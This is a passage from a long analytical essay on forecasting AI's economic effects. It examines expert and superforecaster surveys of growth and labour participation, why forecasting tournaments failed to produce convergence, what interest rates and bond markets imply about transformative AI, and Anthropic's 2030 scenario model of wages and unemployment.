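|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Population ageing, rather than AI, accounts for much of the expected fall in labour force participation. Economists expect a rate of 59.2 percent in 2050 even if AI progress is slow. They expect rapid progress to lower it by another 4.2 points, or about 11 million people at today's population.

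Doubts about AI progress do not explain economists' modest growth forecasts, because their median forecast for 2030 is only 3.3 percent growth even if progress is rapid. Their medians are 2.6 percent in the moderate scenario and 2.0 percent in the slow one. Weighted by the probabilities they gave the three scenarios, these medians average 2.5 percent, which is their overall forecast.

They most often explained this by pointing to the delays seen with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. According to Karger and colleagues, the 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles. Some respondents thought that GDP might stop being a useful measure, or that the United States might no longer exist.

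No group's median forecast is close to the 30 percent growth in some models of full automation. Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* concludes that the divide between economists and technologists mostly disappears once both have to give forecasts, "except where it matters most". The forecasts for 2030 fit this conclusion. But if growth stayed for twenty years at the rates forecast for 2050 under rapid progress, the economy would double at the economists' rate and grow 2.8-fold at the AI experts' rate.

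Medians also hide extreme views. Bayesian Investor, a member of a similar panel of forecasters, gave a 10 percent chance that growth between 2030 and 2050 would be at least 85 percent a year. Economists and superforecasters gave the same chance to growth of at least 5 percent a year.

The survey has weaknesses too. Of 4,866 experts invited, 147 completed it, and the final sample includes only two economists from the group chosen for being well known. The survey displayed past growth prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards it. A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* warns that small choices in survey design can have enormous effects, and mentions a case where the wording of a question changed the result by a factor of 750,000.

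### Disagreement about AI and about its effects

Economists disagree about how likely rapid progress is. A quarter of them give it a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter give it 20 percent or more. If one economist chose 6.7 percent and another chose 20 percent, but both used the median growth forecasts above for each scenario, their overall growth forecasts for 2030 would differ by only 0.13 percentage points. Economists disagree much more about the effects of progress. Even in the rapid scenario, a quarter expect growth of 2.9 percent or less and a quarter expect 4.5 percent or more.

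Karger and colleagues extended this comparison to the whole range of outcomes economists considered possible. They divided the variance, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are, into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Growth by 2030 | Growth by 2050 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about what happens in a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about what happens in a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
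| Each economist's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement between economists accounts for 16.4 percent of the spread in growth forecasts for 2030, and 98 percent of that disagreement is about AI's effects. The largest part of the spread comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts, which is high for most of them. If AI progress is rapid, their typical range for annual growth by 2050 is 1 to 7 percent.

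These percentages depend on who answered. Disagreement about AI progress can't matter much among people who think rapid progress would add only one point to growth. For someone who expects 30 percent growth after rapid progress and 2.5 percent otherwise, raising the chance of rapid progress from 6.7 to 20 percent would add 3.7 points to expected growth. The table therefore describes disagreement among economists better than it describes their dispute with people who expect explosive growth.

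The scenarios also stop in 2030. Two economists who agree on the state of AI in that year could still expect very different progress over the next two decades, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about economic effects. Karger and colleagues also mention that two people could imagine different AI systems from the same description. They think this had a limited effect, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

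### A tournament built to produce agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, had already tried to bring opposing forecasters together. From June to October 2022, it held a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants earned rewards for explaining their reasoning clearly and for predicting the other group's forecasts, which should have encouraged them to learn the other side's best arguments.

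One question in the forecasting tournament was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any single year before 2100. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the median superforecaster initially put the probability at 5 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 25 percent. After months of argument, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent and the AI experts' was still 25 percent, so the gap had grown from fivefold to tenfold (Asterisk gives twelvefold, which doesn't match its own figures). Results were similar on the tournament's other questions, and Karger et al. (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, report "minimal convergence of beliefs" overall.

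Participants had dozens of questions to answer, so perhaps they spent too little time on each other's arguments about AI. To test this, the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly, eleven on each side. They spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the opposing arguments to the other side's satisfaction, but they did not converge either. The study was published in *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg et al. (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

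The main question in this follow-up was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100, although Asterisk presents the follow-up as part of the dispute about growth. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the worried group put the chance at 20 percent and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent. The result is good evidence that more time and effort don't settle disputes about AI's distant future, but it is only indirect evidence about forecasts of growth.

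### Weak arguments and starting beliefs

The *Asterisk* essay attributes the deadlock to weak arguments on both sides. The essay has no byline, but its writer is almost certainly the economist Matt Clancy. The writer is a sceptic who debated explosive growth in the magazine in 2023, and that debate, *The Great Inflection?*, was between Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote *Explosive growth from AI automation*.

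He argues that people adjust their initial beliefs when they see new evidence, and that weak evidence should not change those beliefs much. His example is Jones and Tonetti's growth model, whose results range from near-normal to explosive growth. Someone who doubts explosive growth can accept the model and choose assumptions that rule out such growth. He thinks these initial beliefs come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI.

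Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how this works:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if explosive growth is coming ÷ chance of it if not)

Suppose the US economy grows by 4 percent in 2028, and two forecasters both think such a year has a 20 percent chance if explosive growth is coming and a 10 percent chance otherwise. Because the evidence is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming, each forecaster's odds of explosive growth double. A forecaster who started at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, moves to 2 to 19, or about 9.5 percent. One who started at 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3, moves to 2 to 3, or 40 percent.

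| How many times likelier the evidence is if explosive growth is coming | Belief that started at 5% | Belief that started at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 14% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 40% |
| 5 | 21% | 63% |
| 19 | 50% | 86% |
| 100 | 84% | 97% |

Two people can therefore see the same evidence, agree on what it means, respond correctly and still end up further apart. In the example, the gap between them grows from 20 to 30.5 percentage points. To reach 50 percent, the sceptic would need evidence that is 19 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not. In the dispute about catastrophe, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming to move someone from 0.12 percent to 20 percent.

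Several pieces of weak evidence can together change a forecast substantially. Five independent observations, each twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not, would raise a forecaster's probability of such growth from 5 percent to 63 percent, or from 25 percent to 91 percent. Debates seldom provide that much new evidence, because the participants have heard most of the arguments before. Someone who has already taken an argument about bottlenecks into account has no reason to change their forecast when they hear it again.

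The explanation risks being circular, as its author admits, since he could call any argument weak simply because it failed to persuade. It also doesn't fully fit the tournament results. When the superforecasters dropped from 5 to 2.5 percent, they responded as if the arguments were about half as likely to come up in a world headed for explosive growth as in one that wasn't. If the AI experts had read the same arguments in the same way, they would have dropped from 25 to about 14 percent, but their median didn't change. Medians can hide changes by individuals, but the two groups most likely judged the same arguments differently. If so, their starting beliefs don't fully explain the disagreement.

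### Incentives, loyalty and missing feedback

People might also be judging the arguments by what suits them. In *Why smart people make weak arguments*, May suspects that AI executives believe their own hype, and that writers and artists accept poor arguments against AI because it threatens their livelihoods. Such bias probably influences public debate, but it explains less about the tournament, because superforecasters have no obvious financial interest in slow growth.

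Some people have also bet their own money on their views. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reports that Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against growth of 15 percent or more by the end of 2033, while the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on it. These odds are fair for someone who thinks such growth has a 20 percent chance. MacAskill's side may need to think it more likely than that to justify the bet, because an extra $240,000 would matter less to them in a much richer economy. The size of the stakes suggests that both sides sincerely hold their views, though those views could still be biased.

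Group loyalty is another possible cause of disagreement. In Programmable Mutter's *The Acemoglu Wars Are All About AI*, Farrell discusses an Economist article that questioned whether Acemoglu's scholarship justified his reputation. He sees it as part of a campaign by technology executives, investors and economics bloggers who want unhindered technological progress. Such loyalty could explain the tone of some disputes about AI. But if it drove the forecasts, we would expect large differences between groups and small ones within them, and Karger and colleagues found the opposite.

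The two sides may also have evidence that is hard to put into an argument. Someone who has watched AI systems take over more of their own programming every few months has learned something a written summary may not convey. A prominent economist told Hindustan Times he was shocked by how few of his colleagues had even tried to speak with Anthropic or OpenAI. An economist who has spent twenty years watching promising technologies disappoint also has evidence of this kind.

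The lack of feedback seems to deserve more weight than any of these. In the tournament, the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. If differences in knowledge were the only cause, their short-range forecasts should have stood out too. The pattern makes more sense if people look for evidence that supports their view, and do so more freely when they don't expect the outcome to embarrass them, as with a forecast made in 2022 about 2100.

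### Who has been right so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group of forecasters had assigned to the AI advances that later occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
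| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. By Bayes' rule, the four results would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1 if they were independent. But all four reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models. If we count them as one surprise and compare the average probabilities, 24.6 percent for the experts and 9.7 percent for the superforecasters, they favour the experts by only 2.5 to 1.

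The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as they did. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. Accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to forecasters' views on the risks of the coming century.

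More recent forecasts of AI progress have also been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with predictions by Todd and several groups. In 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 percent a year early and 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics by about 2054. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to confirm it.

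Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what the company heads predicted for the next six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. Their financial stake in AI evidently didn't make them worse at forecasting its abilities than people without one.

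### From AI's abilities to its economic effects

This record is a reason to give rapid progress a higher probability than economists did, but doing so would change their growth forecasts only slightly. If they raised the chance of the rapid scenario from 14 to 50 percent and kept their other views, their growth forecast for 2030 would rise from 2.5 to 2.8 percent. Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate panel in February 2026, whose members thought rapid progress was more likely but gave much the same economic forecasts.

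Anyone who wants to show that economists are too cautious therefore has to challenge what they expect highly capable AI to do to the economy, and test scores provide little evidence about that. So far their economic forecasts have held up. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment, as most forecasters predicted. But he predicted this too, while giving a significant chance to human-level AI by 2030, so the result doesn't favour either side.

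Adoption and revenue come between AI's abilities and its effect on GDP, and forecasters have underestimated both. Most expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. This is modest evidence that AI is spreading faster than economists assume. Still, $100 billion is well under 1 percent of US output, and customers' spending on AI doesn't show how much more they produce with it. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

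In the trials with programmers and laboratory novices, forecasters expected AI to help people far more than it did, even though they and their peers had been underestimating its test scores. The results may not hold for newer models, but they show that someone can underestimate what AI can do and still overestimate how much it helps.

The economic forecasts for 2030 will be the first that researchers can check, but they may not settle much of the disagreement between economists and AI experts. If AI progress is rapid, economists expect growth of 3.3 percent and AI experts expect 3.7 percent. The economists' typical range runs from 1.2 to 5.5 percent, so growth of 3 or 4 percent would be consistent with both groups' views. The groups differ more clearly about 2050, but researchers can't check those forecasts for decades.

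## What financial markets imply

Nobody can check a growth forecast for 2050 yet, but investors already stake money on the distant future. Someone who buys a 30-year government bond in 2026 is lending until 2056 and has to consider what the money will be worth to them then.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation, should rise well before transformative AI arrives. A couple who expect to be ten times richer in 2040 have little reason to give up a holiday now to spend more then, and if they instead expected AI to kill everyone by 2040, they would have no reason to save for the years after. If many people held either belief, fewer would lend and more would want to borrow, which would push real interest rates up.

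In a simple version of the argument, the real interest rate on a one-year loan is:

r = ρ − ln E[exp(−γg)]

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth of people's consumption over the year. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With γ = 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. ρ measures impatience and includes the yearly risk of extinction, so a 2 percent risk adds about 2 percentage points to r. E is the probability-weighted average over everything people think might happen, and ln is the natural logarithm.

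If ρ = 0, γ = 1 and everyone is certain of 2 percent growth, the interest rate is 2 percent. If people instead see a one-in-five chance of 30 percent growth and otherwise expect 2 percent, the average discount factor is 0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.741 = 0.932, which gives a rate of about 7 percent. This is slightly below average growth of 7.6 percent because savers care more about outcomes in which they are poorer. With certain growth of 30 percent and ρ at 1 percent, Chow and colleagues get a rate of 31 percent.

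Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, a government might seize the profits from transformative AI, and the company that develops it may not be on the stock market. Faster growth would also raise interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today.

### Thirty years instead of one

The effect on long-term bonds is much smaller than the one-year example suggests. Suppose people see a one-in-five chance that growth will jump to 30 percent ten years from now and stay there, and otherwise expect 2 percent. The same formula, applied to all 30 years at once, gives a 30-year rate of 2.7 percent a year, up only slightly from 2 percent.

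If growth explodes, an extra dollar in year 30 will be worth almost nothing to people who are hundreds of times richer. Investors who see a one-in-five chance of this therefore value the 30-year bond almost entirely for the other four fifths of cases, and its price falls by about a fifth. That raises its annual yield by about 0.74 percentage points. Even faster growth would hardly add to this, and a one-in-five chance of extinction would have the same effect.

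| Chance of explosive growth or extinction before the bond matures | Largest rise in the 10-year rate | Largest rise in the 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made their argument in a January 2023 post, *AGI and the EMH*. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. The US 30-year real interest rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, and they argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong.

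According to the table, if investors had thought transformative AI was 90 percent likely, they would have accepted a rate of about minus 6 percent without the prospect of AI, given that they accepted 1.6 percent with it. That is hard to believe, so the 1.6 percent rate is good evidence that investors were not confident of transformative AI within 30 years. But it is compatible with a 20 percent chance, because the rate without AI would then have been about 0.9 percent.

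### Growth expectations and actual rates

Chow and colleagues used forecasters' expectations for up to 89 countries to test the link between growth and interest rates. When expected growth over the next ten years rose by 1 percentage point, the ten-year real rate rose by 0.53 points on average. But changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes. The researchers also left out cases where expected GDP growth moved by more than half a point between consecutive surveys, so applying the result to a jump in growth from 2 to 30 percent goes far beyond the data.

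The evidence on how the risk of death affects saving comes mostly from risks to individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. This supports the idea that people save less if they expect to die sooner, but an illness is different from a risk that everyone shares.

Real rates have risen since 2020, though much less than they would if investors were confident of explosive growth. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch 2026) estimates from bond prices that the natural rate rose by about 1 percentage point between the lows of 2020 and 2021 and the end of 2025. The natural rate is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein 2026) argued in August that, judging by the 1990s, real rates were still lower than a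 lasting productivity boom would imply.

Even the rise of 1 point has no agreed explanation, and Christensen and Rudebusch call it a puzzle. They added up the changes in the natural rate in the three days around each of 52 pieces of US budget news, and the total was about a fifth of the rise. Their estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around major AI releases. If specialists cannot explain a change of 1 point, nobody can confidently detect the 0.7 points that a one-in-five chance of transformative AI might add.

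*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; latest version July 2026) also finds that rates fall around AI releases, based on 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US government bond yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. PIMCO, a bond investor, reports a similar pattern for 43 release days.

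This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts for good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi found that the falls were larger than those around randomly chosen dates and persisted when any single release was left out. But the evidence is weaker over their longer window, where the result could be due to chance according to one of their two main tests.

### Nordhaus's tests

An approaching acceleration in growth might also show up in ordinary economic statistics. William Nordhaus looked for signs of one in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defines a singularity as a point after which advances in computing make growth rise sharply and keep accelerating. In his analysis, whether one occurs depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs.

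*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about Nordhaus's paper, lists six tests of whether a singularity is approaching. Productivity growth should speed up as one nears, but it was slowing. The share of income going to owners of capital should approach 100 percent, because machines would do more and more of the work. Cunningham reports that Nordhaus found little evidence for either trend. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which is interpreted in the post as not before 2100.

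His data end before ChatGPT, but the productivity figures have not changed much since. Klein's newsletter The Overshoot puts recent US productivity growth only slightly above its 2004 to 2019 trend, and attributes the excitement more to expectations than to anything visible in the data.

These tests could give very little warning. Suppose a fully automated part of the economy accounts for 0.1 percent of output and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 2 percent a year. Total growth is 2.1 percent in the first year and still below 3 percent in the fourth, but almost 20 percent by the ninth. An economist who ran the tests in the fourth year would probably find nothing unusual. Nordhaus's results are therefore evidence against an acceleration that was already well under way when he wrote, but only weak evidence about one that had not yet started.

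The tests also depend on his model, which Chow and colleagues describe as one of many sets of assumptions that economists have used for AI and growth. If growth accelerated for a different reason, the warning signs might be different.

### Whose consumption grows

The g in the interest-rate formula is the consumption growth of people who buy bonds. If the economy grows by 11 percent a year but these people expect their own consumption to fall by 1 percent a year, the formula gives a rate of minus 1 percent. They would save because they expect to be poorer.

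Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca that models an economy with AI that can automate most human work. In the model, AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent, but the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. Investors earn over 20 percentage points more on shares than on safe assets, up from 6. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI in this model can move wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the wages of people who hold bonds may lose value.

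In a model by Ricardo Caballero, the gains from AI go mainly to rich people, who save a larger share of what they have. The supply of savings therefore grows and interest rates fall. This can happen even if bondholders don't expect to be poorer.

Another possibility is that investors would accept a lower rate from the US government because faster growth would make its debt easier to repay. But the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the AI releases, which counts against this explanation.

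Andrews and Farboodi cite one finding that favours the explanations based on who gains. Daniel Björkegren finds that yields fall when companies release models they keep under their own control, but rise when they release models anyone can download and run. Investors may expect the gains from downloadable models to reach more people, but this is only one possible reading, and Andrews and Farboodi say their own data can't settle which explanation is right.

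Faster growth might also fail to raise interest rates if extra money stayed just as useful to people as they got richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can mean more of today's goods or new kinds of goods. A person with ten times as much of today's food and furniture may have little use for more money, but might still save hard for a treatment that adds twenty healthy years. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. The link could also break if people cared only about how much they had compared with others. Neither exception applies to the link between extinction risk and interest rates.

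### Betting against the market

If traders underestimated AI, better-informed investors could in principle profit by selling 30-year bonds short, which would push rates up. They would borrow bonds, sell them and buy them back later, ideally at a lower price. For a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end, a rise in the rate from 2 to 3 percent lowers the price by about 26 percent. But if the rate first falls to 1 percent, the price rises by 35 percent, and the short seller may have to close the position long before it becomes clear that they were right about AI.

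The profit also depends on other investors changing their minds early enough. If they do so only after growth has exploded, the short seller gets paid when an extra dollar matters least. If AI kills everyone, there is no profit at all. Few people therefore have a strong reason to correct the price decades in advance, even if they are sure it is wrong.

A successful bet might not prove much about AI either. According to *AGI and the EMH*, the US 30-year real rate was below zero in March 2022 and reached 1.6 percent by the end of the year. Someone who had bet on higher rates then because of AI would have made a large profit, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of November, and central banks were raising interest rates that year to fight inflation.

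Borrowing for data centres could mislead investors in a similar way. In 2026 a Reuters columnist cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies would invest $7.6 trillion in AI over five years. He thought this spending might be affecting bonds and shares more than that month's oil shock. Heavy borrowing to build data centres can raise interest rates even if the data centres turn out to be a bad investment.

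The spending does show what the companies expect. Andrews and Farboodi report that Wachter and Wachter (2026) combine it with industry forecasts in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* and infer high expected GDP growth, with large uncertainty. Pension funds, banks and many other bond buyers do not share the AI industry's outlook, so investment and interest rates can imply different forecasts.

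### The theory that traders use

Investors also need some theory of how AI affects interest rates, and even central bankers disagree about the direction. Christensen and Rudebusch contrast the views of Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, and Kevin Warsh, its chair. Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate of interest because firms will want to invest more and households that expect higher wages may save less. Warsh expects AI to hold down inflation, which would allow the Federal Reserve to keep rates lower without overheating the economy.

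After an impressive AI release, traders who agree with Warsh might buy bonds and traders who agree with Barr might sell them, even if both groups have the same view of AI's abilities. The change in price would then depend on which group traded more money, and an observer who assumed that all traders reasoned like Chow and colleagues would draw the wrong conclusion about what traders expected from AI.

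Traders have good reason to look for information others have missed, and market prices can combine what thousands of them know. But no trader has seen an economy with transformative AI. They rely on the same test scores, historical comparisons and growth models as everyone else, and many read economists' forecasts. Low interest rates and economists' forecasts of modest growth therefore shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence against explosive growth.

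## Scenarios and decisions without a reliable forecast

A finance ministry planning its spending for 2030 has to make assumptions about AI, even though neither forecasters nor bond prices provide a reliable figure. It can still work out what would follow from several different assumptions, then look for a plan that would be adequate under all of them.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a September 2026 paper by Korinek and colleagues, describes scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change in the United States up to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. The Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI developer Anthropic, published the paper. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), the company acknowledges that it does not know how AI will affect the economy.

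### From AI's progress to wages and unemployment

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, about 62 percent of the total, include managers, teachers, programmers and sales staff. The other group includes builders, cooks and care workers, whose tasks AI does not affect in the model. Each scenario sets how much work AI can do, how often people use it for that work and how much it saves. With the inputs given earlier for the task formula, people use AI for 4, 12 or 30 percent of all work by the start of 2030, depending on the scenario, measured by what that work paid in 2024. The model's figure for mid-2026 is 1.4 percent.

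The effect on workers depends on whether AI helps or replaces them. If an insurance clerk writes letters with an AI assistant, letters become cheaper and the insurer sends more of them, but in the model the extra letters take up only half of the time saved. If AI handles a claim by itself, the whole wage the clerk would have earned for that claim goes to the owners of the machines, even if the insurer saves very little. In the three scenarios, AI replaces the worker in 50, 75 and 90 percent of its uses, and for every 100 tasks it takes over, cognitive workers get 50, 25 and 0 new ones, respectively.

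Output then rises because AI makes tasks cheaper and higher returns attract investment. In the extreme scenario, total factor productivity ends up 13 percent higher than without AI, but GDP is 32 percent higher, mainly because the economy has 56 percent more capital.

Firms need fewer cognitive workers, so the wage that would keep all of them employed falls. Actual wages close only half the gap to that wage each year, and firms lay people off in the meantime. Those people look for work in other occupations, where employers prefer applicants with experience. In normal times, a cognitive worker's search there is only 17 percent as effective as that of someone already in those occupations. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one. Unemployment rises when cognitive jobs disappear faster than people find work in the other occupations.

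| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages of cognitive workers, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages of other workers, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
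| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and the entire gain goes to owners of capital. Cognitive workers' total pay is 31 percent lower, and other workers gain about as much as cognitive workers lose. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, close to what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. Korinek and colleagues point out that no country has made transfers on that scale in response to technological change.

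Growth of 15 percent would not last in this model, because AI's abilities and its use both follow S-curves. People use AI for 17 percent of all work at the start of 2029 and 30 percent a year later, but the share can never pass 62 percent because people still do the manual work in this model. Growth in the extreme scenario is therefore a very fast catch-up, unlike the accelerating growth in the models of full automation.

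### What the results depend on

In the model, Korinek and colleagues choose values for how much work AI will be able to do in 2030 and how quickly firms will adopt it, rather than predicting them from test scores. Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* reports Anthropic's view that the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI and very rapid adoption. But the equations do not model self-improvement itself, only an assumed rise in how much AI saves per task.

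In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says he expects AI to become very good but to enter the economy more slowly. Korinek, who now heads Anthropic's work on the economics of transformative AI, adds that AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

Two other assumptions have little to do with AI but largely determine who loses. One is how readily investors supply more capital. In the extreme scenario, average wages end up 10 percent higher than without AI. They would instead end up 9 percent lower if capital responded a third as strongly to higher returns, and 30 percent higher if investors supplied any amount of capital at the usual return.

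The outcome also depends on how fast wages adjust. If cognitive workers' wages fell immediately to the level that balances supply and demand, they would end up 42 percent lower than without AI, and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, they would end up 3 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. Even a forecaster who knew exactly what AI could do in 2030 would not know which outcome to expect.

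The three scenarios also assume that faster change is more disruptive to workers, though speed and disruption could vary separately. In a footnote, Korinek and colleagues combine AI progress from the substantial scenario with the extreme scenario's assumptions about replacement, new tasks and job search, and make capital slow to respond. GDP is 7.2 percent higher, but workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Protecting cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the economy's gain. A government that planned only for the three main scenarios would miss this one, in which there is far less new wealth to share.

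The paper's model also leaves out the fall in demand that follows job losses. For example, a programmer who loses her job stops eating out, and the restaurant may then dismiss a cook. The model also excludes financial crises, political reactions and rapid progress in robotics, and the robotics omission is the main reason it stops in 2030. The analysis is narrow and the paper states its limits clearly, but these limits seldom appear in headlines about 15 percent growth.

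Anthropic sells AI and would benefit if people thought AI was very powerful. It also campaigns for particular policies. In a June 2026 framework, it described the central challenge as sharing the gains rather than stimulating growth (Anthropic, 2026). That view fits the extreme scenario better than the modest one, in which there is little to share.

However, the inputs do not look inflated. The scenarios start from productivity gains of 35 to 57 percent, in line with trials and company records, and even the extreme one only reaches 123 percent. An estimate from conversations with Claude is much higher, implying that AI makes people about five times as productive at a task. The choice of scenarios is easier to criticise. AI raises GDP and average wages in all three, and none includes AI companies failing to earn back what they have invested.

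Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own assumptions and see how much such choices matter. Korinek and colleagues entered US adults' survey answers. The median result is GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030, close to the substantial scenario, but the middle half of results ranges from 3 to 19 percent. About 30 percent of respondents expect AI to save no time on tasks that suit it. Only 3,259 of the 10,980 people surveyed answered every question the calculation needed, so the results may not represent the rest.

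### Working backwards from an outcome

Scenarios usually start from assumptions and work out the results. Alex Imas proposes starting from an outcome and asking what would have to be true for it to happen. Imas and Ben Moll do this when they list five conditions for double-digit growth. They consider growth above 10 percent very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

The Anthropic Institute's model can also run in this direction. Suppose someone claims that AI will make total factor productivity 10 percent higher by 2030. To a first approximation, the model says:

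share of work done with AI = ln(1.10) ÷ (labour share × saving per task)

The saving is again the fall in the logarithm of the cost. With a labour share of 60 percent and the substantial scenario's saving of 0.45, people would have to use AI for 35 percent of all work, compared with 1.4 percent in mid-2026. That 35 percent is more than half of all cognitive work. With the extreme scenario's saving of 0.80, they would have to use it for 20 percent of all work. The person making the claim then has to defend a statement about AI use in offices in 2030, which researchers can test with surveys and company records much sooner than a statement about GDP.

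Working backwards helps most when people disagree about the outcome, because it shows which facts they disagree about. The list of conditions depends on the model. Erdil and Besiroglu's model, for example, does not require all five of Moll and Imas's conditions. A long list can also make an outcome look less likely than it is, because the conditions may all depend on the same breakthrough.

No established method predicts AI's effects on society from its abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for RAND, distinguishes three dates: when an AI system first has an ability, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes society. Most forecasting methods address the first date and few address the last. The field's influential models also lack independent validation. For example, nobody has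 systematically replicated or stress-tested the two best-known models that forecast AI progress from computing power.

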